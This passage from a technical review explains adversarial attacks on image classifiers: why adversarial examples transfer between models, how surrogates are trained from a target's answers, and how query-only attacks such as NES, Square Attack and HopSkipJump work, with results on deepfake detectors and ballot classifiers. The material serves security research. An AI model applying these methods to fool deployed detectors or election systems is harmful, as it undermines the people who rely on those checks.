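In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) compared five kinds of MNIST classifier: logistic regression, linear SVMs, decision trees, deep networks and nearest neighbors, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar training images. They split the training data into five parts and trained one model of each kind on each part. Adversarial examples made for one logistic regression model fooled the other logistic regression models more than 94% of the time. Between deep networks, the rate was at least 49%. SVMs, trees and nearest neighbors were more resistant to examples made for other models of their own kind.

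The researchers then trained one model of each kind on all the data. Examples made for logistic regression fooled the SVM 91% of the time, the decision tree 87% and a majority vote of all five models 44%. The deep network was the hardest to fool, fooled between 0.8% and 38% of the time. These results do not give a fair ranking of surrogates, because the perturbations made for the decision tree were only about a tenth as large as the others.

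All five models took raw pixels as input. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that instead use a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the direction of edges in each part of an image. They attacked a deep network, VGG16, on CIFAR-10 and gave the altered images to the HOG classifiers. FGSM with a budget of 4/255 reduced the classifiers' accuracy by between 17% and 59% of its original value.

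The larger drops in accuracy are misleading because the altered images came from the classifiers' own training data. One kernel SVM fell from 74.3% to 31.0%, but it scored only 33.4% on new, unaltered images. The perturbations may have done little more than stop it from recognizing memorized images. The linear SVM is better evidence because it had hardly memorized anything, with 42.0% accuracy on training images and 41.3% on new ones. The attack still lowered its accuracy to 27.4%.

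### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, started from the same approximation as FGSM, that the loss is linear near the input. Let g be the target's gradient and ĝ the surrogate's. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε moves the full distance along ĝ, and the target's loss rises by about:

g·δ = ε‖g‖₂ cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two gradients. With full access, the attacker would move along g and raise the loss by ε‖g‖₂, so cos θ is the fraction of this white-box increase that the transferred attack achieves. If the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the surrogate's is (4, 3), the fraction is 24/25, or 96%. If the surrogate's is (4, −3), the fraction is zero. The length of g also matters, because a target with a large gradient is easier to fool using any surrogate.

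A third factor is how irregular the surrogate's loss is. A complex model's loss can have many small peaks that depend on its training data, and an attack may climb a peak that the target's loss lacks. Simpler surrogates have smoother losses, and adversarial examples made on them usually transfer better. Demontis and colleagues confirmed that all three factors matter on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. This account also fits the MNIST tests, where logistic regression worked well as a surrogate, but it does not explain why two separately trained models should have similar gradients.

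### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions lead from an image to a misclassification. Suppose a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed. A step of the same length in another direction then works if at least a fifth of it lies along the gradient. At most 25 perpendicular steps can meet this condition, because the squares of the fractions lying along the gradient add up to at most 1, and 25 × 0.2² = 1.

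On MNIST, the researchers found an average of 44 such directions for one fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image, they found 15 directions, but only about two transferred. All the perturbations had an L2 length of up to 5, which is large for MNIST, where images of different digits can be closer together than that.

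Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between models' decision boundaries. In the direction of an attack, the average image was 1.64 from the first network's boundary, and the two networks' boundaries were typically only 0.32 apart. A perturbation that goes slightly past one network's boundary will therefore often fool the other network too. This explains why Szegedy and colleagues' minimal perturbations transferred poorly until the researchers enlarged them. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

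Some perturbations transfer even though the attacker used no model to make them. In one experiment, researchers shifted images of 3s and 7s along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A shift of length 4 reduced accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one.

But two models can both be vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues modified a dataset so that two central pixels had opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A quadratic model can classify these images by multiplying the two pixels, while a linear model cannot use them and has to rely on the rest of the image. Small perturbations still fooled each model, but those made for one no longer fooled the other. On the original images, more than 60% of adversarial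 examples had transferred. Transfer therefore depends on the models having learned similar features.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that models share many features that people cannot see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish:

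- **Useful features**, for which the average of y·f(x) is positive, so the feature helps to predict the class.
- **Robust features**, for which the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses the worst permitted perturbation for each image.

An animal's outline might have an average score of 0.6, where positive scores favor the correct class, and an attacker might be able to lower it by 0.1. A faint texture might average 0.8, but the attacker can lower it by 1. Ordinary training rewards a model for using both features and favors the texture. The texture is useful but non-robust because an attack lowers its average to −0.2, which points to the wrong class, while the outline still averages 0.5.

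To find out whether real images contain such features, the researchers ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Pick a new class for each training image, and add a small perturbation that makes the network predict that class.
3. Label the altered image with the new class. A picture that still looks like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. Train a second network on these images, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

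The new training set looks completely mislabeled to a person, yet the second network classified ordinary images well. Park and colleagues' network later did the same in a similar experiment. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also help identify real cats.

The perturbations might add a trace of visible cat features. When the new classes are random, even a trace could help a network predict the new label, because the original content of the image is unrelated to that label. Ilyas and colleagues therefore also chose the new classes by a fixed rule, for example by relabeling every dog as a cat. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to call dogs cats and do badly on ordinary images.

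They also ran the reverse experiment, building a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained on this set in the ordinary way was somewhat robust to attack.

If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes those features should fool both. This would explain why the networks' gradients align and their decision boundaries are close together. But it does not explain every adversarial example, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool one network without transferring to others. A network trained on his examples does not learn to classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. Nakkiran's result counts against the claim that all adversarial examples are features, but it is compatible with the explanation of transfer because his examples do not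 transfer.

### What do the models need to share?

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested which similarities between models matter most for transfer. They trained 60 detectors of AI-manipulated faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of training images. For each detector, they altered 2,000 fake images, with an L∞ budget of 8/255, to make it classify them as authentic, and tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

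They used versions of two attacks, AutoAttack and Carlini–Wagner. The Carlini–Wagner version required a margin of confidence and averaged its gradient over slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled and noisy copies of the image. The table shows how many percentage points each similarity added to the success rate, with the other properties held fixed.

| What the two detectors share | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner with altered copies |
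|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The effects of pretraining and training data are what one would expect if detectors learn the same non-robust features from the same images. The effect of network design suggests that similar networks also have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to their data. This evidence is indirect because Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or features. They also trained each detector only once.

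The results also support the criticism in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) that earlier studies had ignored the role of the attack. The best surrogate can depend on which attack is used. When Shaar and colleagues switched the surrogate from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the average success rate of their own attack against four other networks rose from 86.5% to 97.2%, while that of another attack, P2FA, fell from 68.1% to 46.0%.

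A low transfer rate from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence of safety. On average, the two attacks fooled other detectors only 7.2% and 19.5% of the time. The rate rose to 64.5% when Mamede and colleagues counted an image as a success if *any* of its altered versions fooled the target, leaving out surrogates with the target's design or its full set of training fakes. This measure allows the attacker 60 to 80 attempts per image, so it describes someone who can keep trying until one works. Nobody can test every possible surrogate. In *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, Cox and Bunzel (2025) suggest choosing some whose internal activations resemble the target's and some whose activations do not, but they have not yet tested this proposal.

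Adversarially trained surrogates provide another test of the explanations for transfer. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) made adversarial examples with an L∞ budget of 16/255 on ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks, then measured the accuracy of larger networks on those examples.

| Surrogate | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
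|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The figures can be compared only within each column, because adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. The adversarially trained surrogates worked better against both kinds of target, and far better against adversarially trained targets.

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so if these features alone explained transfer, the network's adversarial examples should transfer less well to ordinary networks, but they transfer slightly better. The large perturbation budget may be part of the reason. At 16/255, four times the budget of RobustBench's ImageNet track, an attacker can change features that withstand smaller perturbations, and both kinds of network use those features. Awad and colleagues warn that wider use of adversarial training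 could give attackers better surrogates.

### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An attacker without a suitable surrogate can train one. Biggio and colleagues had done this for PDF malware with 100 files labeled by the target. A method that Nicolas Papernot and others published in 2017 needs even less data of the attacker's own, because it creates most of the training inputs:

1. Collect a few inputs of the right kind, such as handwritten digits, and ask the target to label them.
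2. Train a surrogate on the answers.
3. Move each input a small step in the direction that changes the surrogate's score for its label fastest.
4. Ask the target to label the new inputs, add them to the training set and return to step 2.

The third step makes the most informative queries, which lie in the directions where the surrogate's output is most sensitive. However, the training set doubles every round, so Papernot and colleagues slowed its growth by extending only a random sample of the inputs in later rounds. They also showed that the surrogate does not have to be a deep network. Logistic regression and SVM surrogates could match more than 80% of the labels given by several kinds of target, and 800 queries were enough for a successful attack on models hosted by Amazon and Google.

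### Reducing overfitting to the surrogate

An attack that is weaker against the surrogate model can transfer better than a stronger one. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an L∞ budget of 16/255. The basic iterative method fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images and FGSM fooled it on 49.2%, but FGSM did better on every other ordinary network. Hsain and colleagues saw the same reversal between PGD and FGSM on HOG classifiers and on a second deep network.

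The usual explanation is overfitting, meaning that each extra step adapts the perturbation to details of the surrogate's loss that other models do not share. Most methods for improving transfer try to average these details out.

**Momentum** adds up the gradients from successive steps instead of using only the latest one:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

The attack then moves in the direction of the sign of gₜ₊₁. If μ = 1 and two successive normalized gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5), the sum is (1, 0). The second components cancel because they have opposite signs, so a temporary feature of the surrogate's loss has less influence on the path.

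**Random resizing** changes the image's size and pads its edges before each gradient calculation. A perturbation that depends on exact pixel positions in the surrogate stops working after resizing, so the attack has to find one that works more generally.

**Translation** averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, which makes the attack depend less on the exact regions that the surrogate uses. Convolutional networks respond to a shifted image in nearly the same way as to the original, so the attacker can blur a single gradient instead of computing one for each copy.

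**Feature-level losses** use the activity of one of the surrogate's middle layers instead of its final output, because different networks are thought to share more of their middle-layer features than of their final decisions. One such attack, FIA, masks random parts of the image many times and averages the gradient of the output with respect to each feature. This average gives a low weight to features that matter only under a particular mask, so the attack suppresses those that matter consistently.

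In an **ensemble attack**, the attacker crafts a perturbation against several surrogate models at once so that it does not depend on the quirks of any one model. Yanpei Liu and colleagues introduced this approach by averaging the surrogates' predicted probabilities. Later versions average the logits or the losses.

The table shows averages of Wang and colleagues' results, excluding the surrogates. Vision transformers compare patches of an image with one another, so they differ more from ResNet-50 than the other convolutional networks do. The attacks listed from random resizing to FIA also use momentum.

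| Attack | Three other convolutional networks | Four vision transformers | An adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2% | 16.0% | 40.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 29.3% | 12.3% | 39.7% |
| Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Random resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| Translation | 47.9% | 18.5% | 41.7% |
| Feature-level loss (FIA) | 59.1% | 24.7% | 41.1% |
| Ensemble of four convolutional networks | – | 54.4% | 43.4% |

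Translation made the momentum attack slightly less effective against ordinary networks but more effective against several defenses. For example, translation raised the attack's success rate from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model.

The last column overstates the attacks' effect because the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success, even if the model would have misclassified the unaltered image. The weakest and strongest attacks in the table differ by less than four points on this model, so the attacks probably don't cause most of these errors. Newer attacks do affect the model. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, fooled it on 60.9% of images and the four transformers on 94.8%.

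### Why is targeted transfer harder?

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, even a different one from the surrogate's, but a targeted attack has to produce the chosen label on a model that may represent that class differently. The plain ensemble's untargeted examples fooled the four transformers 54.4% of the time. Its targeted examples produced the chosen label on them only 0.6% of the time, even though the attack ran for 300 steps instead of 10 and succeeded about 99% of the time on three of the four surrogates.

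The cross-entropy loss makes the problem worse, because its gradient almost vanishes once the surrogate is confident in the target label. One remedy is to maximize the target label's logit directly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this attack had an average success rate of 14.6% on seven ordinary networks other than the surrogate. Clean feature mixup averaged 47.6%. It mixes the surrogate's internal features with those of unaltered images during the attack, so the perturbation has to produce the target label despite the interference.

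The best result came from L2T, which learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. Its targeted success rate averaged 77.6% on the same seven networks, close to its untargeted rate of 85.5%, though the two runs also used different numbers of steps. Wang and colleagues describe Everywhere Attack as the best of its group, but L2T beat it on all seven networks.

Targeted transfer between ordinary networks is no longer rare, but it remains difficult against defended ones. On the adversarially trained model, almost every targeted attack succeeded on 0.3% of images or fewer. The exception was OPS, which succeeded on 45.2% but averaged only 23.7% on the seven ordinary networks.

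### How much of the reported progress is real?

A new attack can look like an advance because it was compared with a weak one. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, averaged 54.6% on the seven other ordinary networks. Two later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, averaged only 31.5% and 37.7%. AI-FGTM did worse than plain momentum, which averaged 34.3%. Wang and colleagues also found papers that introduced image transformations but compared them only with attacks that changed the gradient calculation, which are generally weaker.

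Studies also differ in ways that are easy to miss. Newer versions of the standard ResNet weights are more robust than the old ones, so the same attack can get different results on what looks like the same model. Some researchers test altered images with unrounded pixel values, although an attacker who submits an image file has to round them. Many recent attacks calculate gradients for several copies of the image at every step, and part of their advantage may come from the extra computation alone.

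The benchmark removes only some of these differences. It gives most untargeted attacks the same ten steps, even though one method may calculate many more gradients per step than another. Its overall averages also include results on the surrogate, which raises the score of any attack with a high white-box success rate.

The latent-space attack by Shaar and colleagues shows how hard it is to compare attacks fairly. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its average success rate was 6.5 points higher than the best alternative, a feature-level attack called BFA. But it used 150 steps with four transformed copies each, or 600 gradients per image, while the other attacks ran with their recommended settings. Its pixel budget was also a soft limit, so the lead may come partly from extra computation and larger perturbations.

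## How can a model be attacked through its answers alone?

An attacker who relies on transfer needs a surrogate model that resembles the target. An attacker who can submit inputs to the target can learn from its answers instead. The number of queries needed depends mostly on whether the answers include a score for each class or only a label.

### Measuring the gradient one value at a time

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, ran the Carlini–Wagner attack without access to gradients. To find out how the loss f depends on one pixel value, their attack raises the value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the results. Let eᵢ be a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, gᵢ the i-th entry of the gradient and cᵢ the curvature of f in that direction. Then:

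f(x + heᵢ) = f(x) + hgᵢ + ½h²cᵢ + …

f(x − heᵢ) = f(x) − hgᵢ + ½h²cᵢ − …

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the curvature term and leaves an estimate whose error shrinks with h²:

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Such methods are called zeroth-order because they use only the values of a function, not its derivatives. The Carlini–Wagner loss compares logits, which the attacker cannot see, so ZOO compares the logarithms of the probabilities instead. If the model returns exact probabilities, the two comparisons give the same result, because ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ equals the difference in logits, Zᵢ − Zⱼ.

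The estimate takes two queries per pixel value. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, takes images of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO therefore picks 128 values at random, estimates only their entries in the gradient, and updates only those values. For large images, it also searches for a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 values and enlarges it to fit the image.

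With these shortcuts, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image. The average L2 distance was 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack. Targeted attacks required many more queries. To get an image of a bagel classified as a "grand piano", Chen and colleagues started with the small perturbation and enlarged the search space twice. The attack first succeeded after 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

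ZOO also needs very precise answers. It used a step of h = 0.0001, but the smallest change an ordinary image file can store is about 0.004. An attacker who has to upload image files would need larger steps and would get rougher estimates.

### Random directions

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixel values at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), draws random vectors u whose entries are independent and have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It estimates the gradient of a score F as the average of:

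(F(x + σu) − F(x − σu)) u / 2σ

For a small σ, the difference divided by 2σ is about g·u, the slope of F in the direction u, so each term is about (g·u)u. The average of these terms over many draws is about g, because the products of different entries of u average 0 and the squares average 1.

Suppose g = (3, 4) and the attacker draws u = (1, 1) and u = (1, −1). The slopes are 7 and −1. Multiplying each draw by its slope gives (7, 7) and (−1, 1), which average to exactly (3, 4). Two draws are enough because there are only two unknowns. For Inception-v3, the attack used 50 queries per estimate, or 25 pairs, for 268,203 unknowns. The cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient is typically about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are almost perpendicular.

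Such a poor estimate is still useful because the attack estimates the gradient again at every step and uses momentum, so the errors partly cancel. Attacks also tolerate large errors in the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of pixel values and random signs for the rest. With ε = 0.05, FGSM still fooled a classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images.

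NES succeeded on 99.2% of targeted attacks against Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries (231 steps), less than 1/45 of the number ZOO would need to estimate a single full gradient.

### Using what the attacker already knows

*Prior Convictions* argues that NES is close to the best possible estimator if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Its proof is weaker than this claim, because for 100 queries it bounds the gap between NES and the optimal estimator by 1.25‖g‖², and the gap can never exceed ‖g‖² anyway. The conclusion is still plausible, because 100 random directions in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, which makes the two estimators almost identical.

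But an attacker can partly predict the gradient. Successive gradients along an attack's path had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last gradient is a good first guess at the next. Neighboring pixels also tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can estimate one value for each 6-by-6 tile, which cuts the number of unknowns by a factor of 36.

The attack that uses both facts is called Bandits, after a branch of optimization in which a player learns only the result of each chosen action. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient and repeats three steps:

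1. Move the image a small distance along v.
2. Draw a random u, and use two queries to compare v + δu with v − δu as directions for raising the loss. (Here δ is a small constant.)
3. Shift v towards the better of the two.

Each step takes two queries, while NES used 100 per step in the same L∞ tests. The table shows untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries when successful | Average on images where NES succeeded |
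|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, reusing past gradients | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, also using tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The averages in the middle row can be misleading because they cover only successful attacks. Reusing past gradients appears to increase the number of queries slightly, but only because the attack now succeeds on harder images. Bandits did not win every comparison. On VGG-16 under L2, it failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%.

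### Random search

An attacker doesn't have to estimate a gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which picks a random direction q from a fixed set of perpendicular directions and tries adding 0.2q to the image. If the probability of the correct class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting 0.2q. If neither helps, it discards q. In the simplest version, each direction is one color value of one pixel.

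Because the directions are perpendicular, the squared lengths of the steps add. After T accepted steps of size ε, the perturbation has an L2 length of √T·ε, so 400 steps of 0.2 give a length of 4. If the step size doubles, the perturbation reaches the same length in a quarter as many steps.

A second version, SimBA-DCT, uses smooth wave patterns from the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, adding or subtracting a low-frequency pattern lowered the correct class's probability 98% of the time, compared with 73% for single pixel values. The median number of queries fell from 944 to 582. With the search restricted to low frequencies, however, about 2.5% of targeted attacks still failed after 60,000 queries, while plain SimBA always succeeded. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, low frequencies gave no advantage.

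Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, point out that SimBA makes only small changes and can never undo a bad one. Their own attack uses nearly the whole budget from the first query. Under L∞, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every color channel by +ε or −ε at random.
2. Pick a random square, and choose +ε or −ε for each color channel inside it.
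3. Keep the new square if it reduces the correct class's lead over its closest rival.
4. Repeat with smaller squares as the search goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, which is about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 image.

Square patches work well against convolutional networks because the first layer slides a small square filter over the image. Each output is a weighted sum of the pixels under the filter, so it can change most when all of those pixels change. For a fixed number of altered pixels, a square patch fits the whole filter in the most positions. With 36 pixels and a 3-by-3 filter, a 6-by-6 square fits it in 16 positions, a 4-by-9 rectangle in 14 and a 3-by-12 rectangle in 10. A strip two pixels wide is too narrow to fit the filter, and 36 scattered pixels usually don't fill a 3-by-3 block anywhere.

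The argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer, but experiments on ResNet-50 are consistent with it. The full attack needed 73 queries on average. Using rectangles instead of squares raised the average to 93, and using scattered pixels raised it to 339. Choosing a separate sign for every pixel in a square raised it to 153, which the argument about shape does not explain.

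Square Attack is also useful to testers who have the model's gradients. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was trained against L∞ attacks, and its gradients are misleading under L2. At an L2 budget of 2.5, PGD with 100 random starts reduced its accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%.

### Walking along the boundary

If a model returns only a label, most small changes to an image don't change its output. Ilyas and colleagues therefore built a score from labels by submitting 50 slightly noisy copies of an image and counting how many received the target label. The attack starts with a picture of the target class, so that some copies receive that label, and gradually moves it towards the original image. Each score takes 50 queries, so the median attack needed 2.7 million queries, roughly 50 times the 49,624 needed when the attacker saw only the top label and its score.

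Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, also started from an image on the wrong side of the boundary, but did not build a score. Their Boundary Attack begins with random noise that the model does not give the original label, or with a picture of the target class if the attack is targeted. It then repeats two moves:

1. Take a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original the same. If the new image is still adversarial, keep it.
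2. Take a small step straight towards the original. Keep this too if the image remains adversarial.

The attack adjusts its step sizes based on the model's answers. The boundary is nearly flat at a small enough scale, so about half of random sideways steps from it stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curve to matter, and the attack shortens them. It stops when it can no longer move towards the original input.

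The Boundary Attack's distances were about as small as those from gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, its median L2 distance was about 0.12, compared with 0.11 for DeepFool and 0.18 for the Carlini–Wagner attack at its default settings. This comparison did not account for the number of queries. In a table compiled by Guo and colleagues, the Boundary Attack took 123,407 queries on average, and its average distance was still 5.98.

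### One round of HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack gets little information from each answer because it steps at random and only keeps or rejects the result. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the answers to estimate which way the boundary faces. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, the original is at (0, 0), and the model gives the wrong label wherever the second value is above 1. A round begins with the attack at the misclassified point (6, 2).

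1. **Find the boundary.** Test the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keep the half of the line that contains the change of label, and repeat. Ten queries locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length. Here it is at (3, 1), which is 3.16 from the original.
2. **Estimate the direction.** Add small random vectors u to the boundary point and ask for the labels. Add up the vectors that give a wrong label and subtract those that do not. The sum points roughly into the misclassified region, which here is the direction (0, 1).
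3. **Step away from the boundary.** Move in that direction, halving the step if the image is no longer misclassified. A step of 2 leads to (3, 3).
4. **Repeat.** The next binary search ends at (1, 1), only 1.41 from the original. Another round reaches a distance of 1.05, close to the minimum of 1.

The binary search has to come first because every small change deep inside either region gives the same label, so the answers contain no information about direction.

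The second step resembles NES with each slope replaced by its sign. In the earlier example with g = (3, 4), the two slopes of 7 and −1 become +1 and −1, and the average of the signed vectors is (0, 1) instead of (3, 4). With many draws spread evenly in all directions, the average approaches the direction of g, but each answer provides less information. *Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump found smaller perturbations than the Boundary Attack and OPT with the same number of queries.

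### What other label-only attacks assume

Later attacks differ mainly in what they take for granted about the boundary. The same two-pixel example shows how.

- **OPT**, by Minhao Cheng and colleagues, assumes that the distance to the boundary changes smoothly with direction. From the original, the boundary is 3.16 away in the direction of (3, 1) and 1.41 away in the direction of (1, 1). OPT measures these distances by binary search and estimates how they change as the direction turns. **Sign-OPT** makes the same assumption but asks only whether a slightly different direction is better. One query at the current distance answers this, with no binary search.
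- **GeoDA** assumes that the boundary is almost flat near the image. At a point on the boundary, it estimates the perpendicular direction, (0, 1) here, and goes that way from the original to find a closer boundary point. Real boundaries curve a little, so it repeats the estimate at each new point and divides its queries among the rounds.
- **SurFree** also assumes a flat boundary but does not estimate its direction. If the boundary is a straight line through (3, 1), the point on it closest to the original must lie on the circle whose diameter runs from (0, 0) to (3, 1). SurFree searches along that circle, then repeats the search in another randomly chosen plane.
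- **RayS** does not need a smooth or flat boundary. It assumes that a good L∞ perturbation changes every value by the same amount, up or down, so only the signs are left to find. It flips the signs of large blocks and then smaller ones, and spends a binary search only when one query shows that the new direction is better.

*ADBA* (2024) uses fewer queries to compare two directions. The attacker tests both at the same distance, and if only one gives a wrong label, that direction is better. If a share p of all directions have crossed the boundary at that distance, the test identifies the better of two random directions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. The best distance to test is therefore the median distance to the boundary, and one version of the attack uses it.

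### How many queries does an attack take?

The table lists the median number of queries for attacks on undefended ImageNet models. The first six rows are from Andriushchenko and colleagues, the next two from Guo and colleagues, and the last three from Ilyas and colleagues. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Attack and what it sees | Goal | Model | Norm and budget | Median queries | Success |
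|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L∞ 0.05 | 11 | 100% |
| SignHunter, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L∞ 0.05 | 39 | 99.9% |
| Bandits, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L∞ 0.05 | 136 | 98.6% |
| Square Attack, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L2 5 | 170 | 99.3% |
| Bandits, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L2 5 | 392 | 93.2% |
| SimBA-DCT, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L2 5 | 467 | 87.3% |
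| SimBA-DCT, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L2, average 3.06 | 582 | 97.8% |
| SimBA, scores | Untargeted | ResNet-50 | L2, average 3.98 | 944 | 98.6% |
| NES, all scores | Targeted | Inception-v3 | L∞ 0.05 | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| NES, top score only | Targeted | Inception-v3 | L∞ 0.05 | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| NES, label only | Targeted | Inception-v3 | L∞ 0.05 | 2.7 million | 90% |

The last three rows best show the effect of hiding the scores, because the model, goal and budget are the same. They can't be compared with the first three, which are for the easier untargeted attack on a different network. The L∞ and L2 rows also describe different attackers.

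The medians cover only successful attacks, which affects comparisons even between attacks on the same model with the same budget. SimBA-DCT has a median of 467 in one test and 582 in another. The gap is probably due in part to the first test's L2 limit of 5, which turned some of the slower attacks into failures. The second test set no such limit, so the distance in its row is the one the attack produced.

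Averages and medians can't be mixed either, because a few difficult images take thousands of queries and raise the average. Square Attack's median on Inception-v3 was 24 queries, but its average was 197. The median can't be compared directly with the averages of 123,407 for the Boundary Attack and 71,100 for OPT. Those two attacks' 100% success rates also mean little, because both start from an image that is already misclassified.

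Square Attack's very low query counts depend on a large perturbation limit. The L∞ limit of 0.05 is more than three times the 4/255 that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the random stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks.

### Combining queries with a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient can save many queries even if its adversarial examples do not transfer. On Inception-v3, by the formula used above for NES, a surrogate gradient with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the target's is as accurate as an estimate from about 2,700 random pairs, or 5,400 queries. Hybrid attacks use such a gradient to choose which queries to send to the target.

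The simplest hybrid makes an adversarial example on the surrogate and, if it fails, uses it as the starting point for a query attack. Shuyu Cheng and colleagues proposed a second kind in 2019, which estimates the gradient using random directions drawn mostly from around the surrogate's gradient. A third uses several surrogates and estimates only how to combine their gradients. With ten surrogates, the attacker estimates ten numbers instead of 268,203, but can find only directions that are combinations of the ten gradients.

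Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts for hybrid attacks leave out the resources needed to train the surrogates, which are large for ImageNet. This objection matters less when the attacker can download trained networks, and more when the target performs an unusual task or uses private data. Making fewer queries also gives a service less of a pattern to detect.

### Ballot classifiers

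Researchers still use query attacks from several years ago as standard tests. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a US ballot is blank or filled, using attacks including Square Attack, RayS, SurFree and ADBA. With an L∞ budget of 16/255, one vision transformer's robust accuracy was 49.4% under ADBA, 49.8% under RayS and 50.0% under Square Attack.

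Seeing the scores therefore did not improve the final result. Three different methods all stopped at about half, which is suspicious. With only two classes, the attacks could most likely flip nearly every image of one class and almost none of the other.

Acharya and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the transformer's answers and attacked the surrogate with a version of Auto-PGD. None of the resulting images fooled the transformer at the same L∞ budget, so in this case attacking the transformer through direct queries worked far better than transferring images from the surrogate.

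SurFree did not fool the transformer on any image, but this is weak evidence against the method because the L∞ attacks could make larger changes. SurFree's L2 budget was 2, while changing all 2,000 pixels of a ballot image by 16/255 gives an L2 distance of 2.8.

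## Do these attacks work against deployed services?

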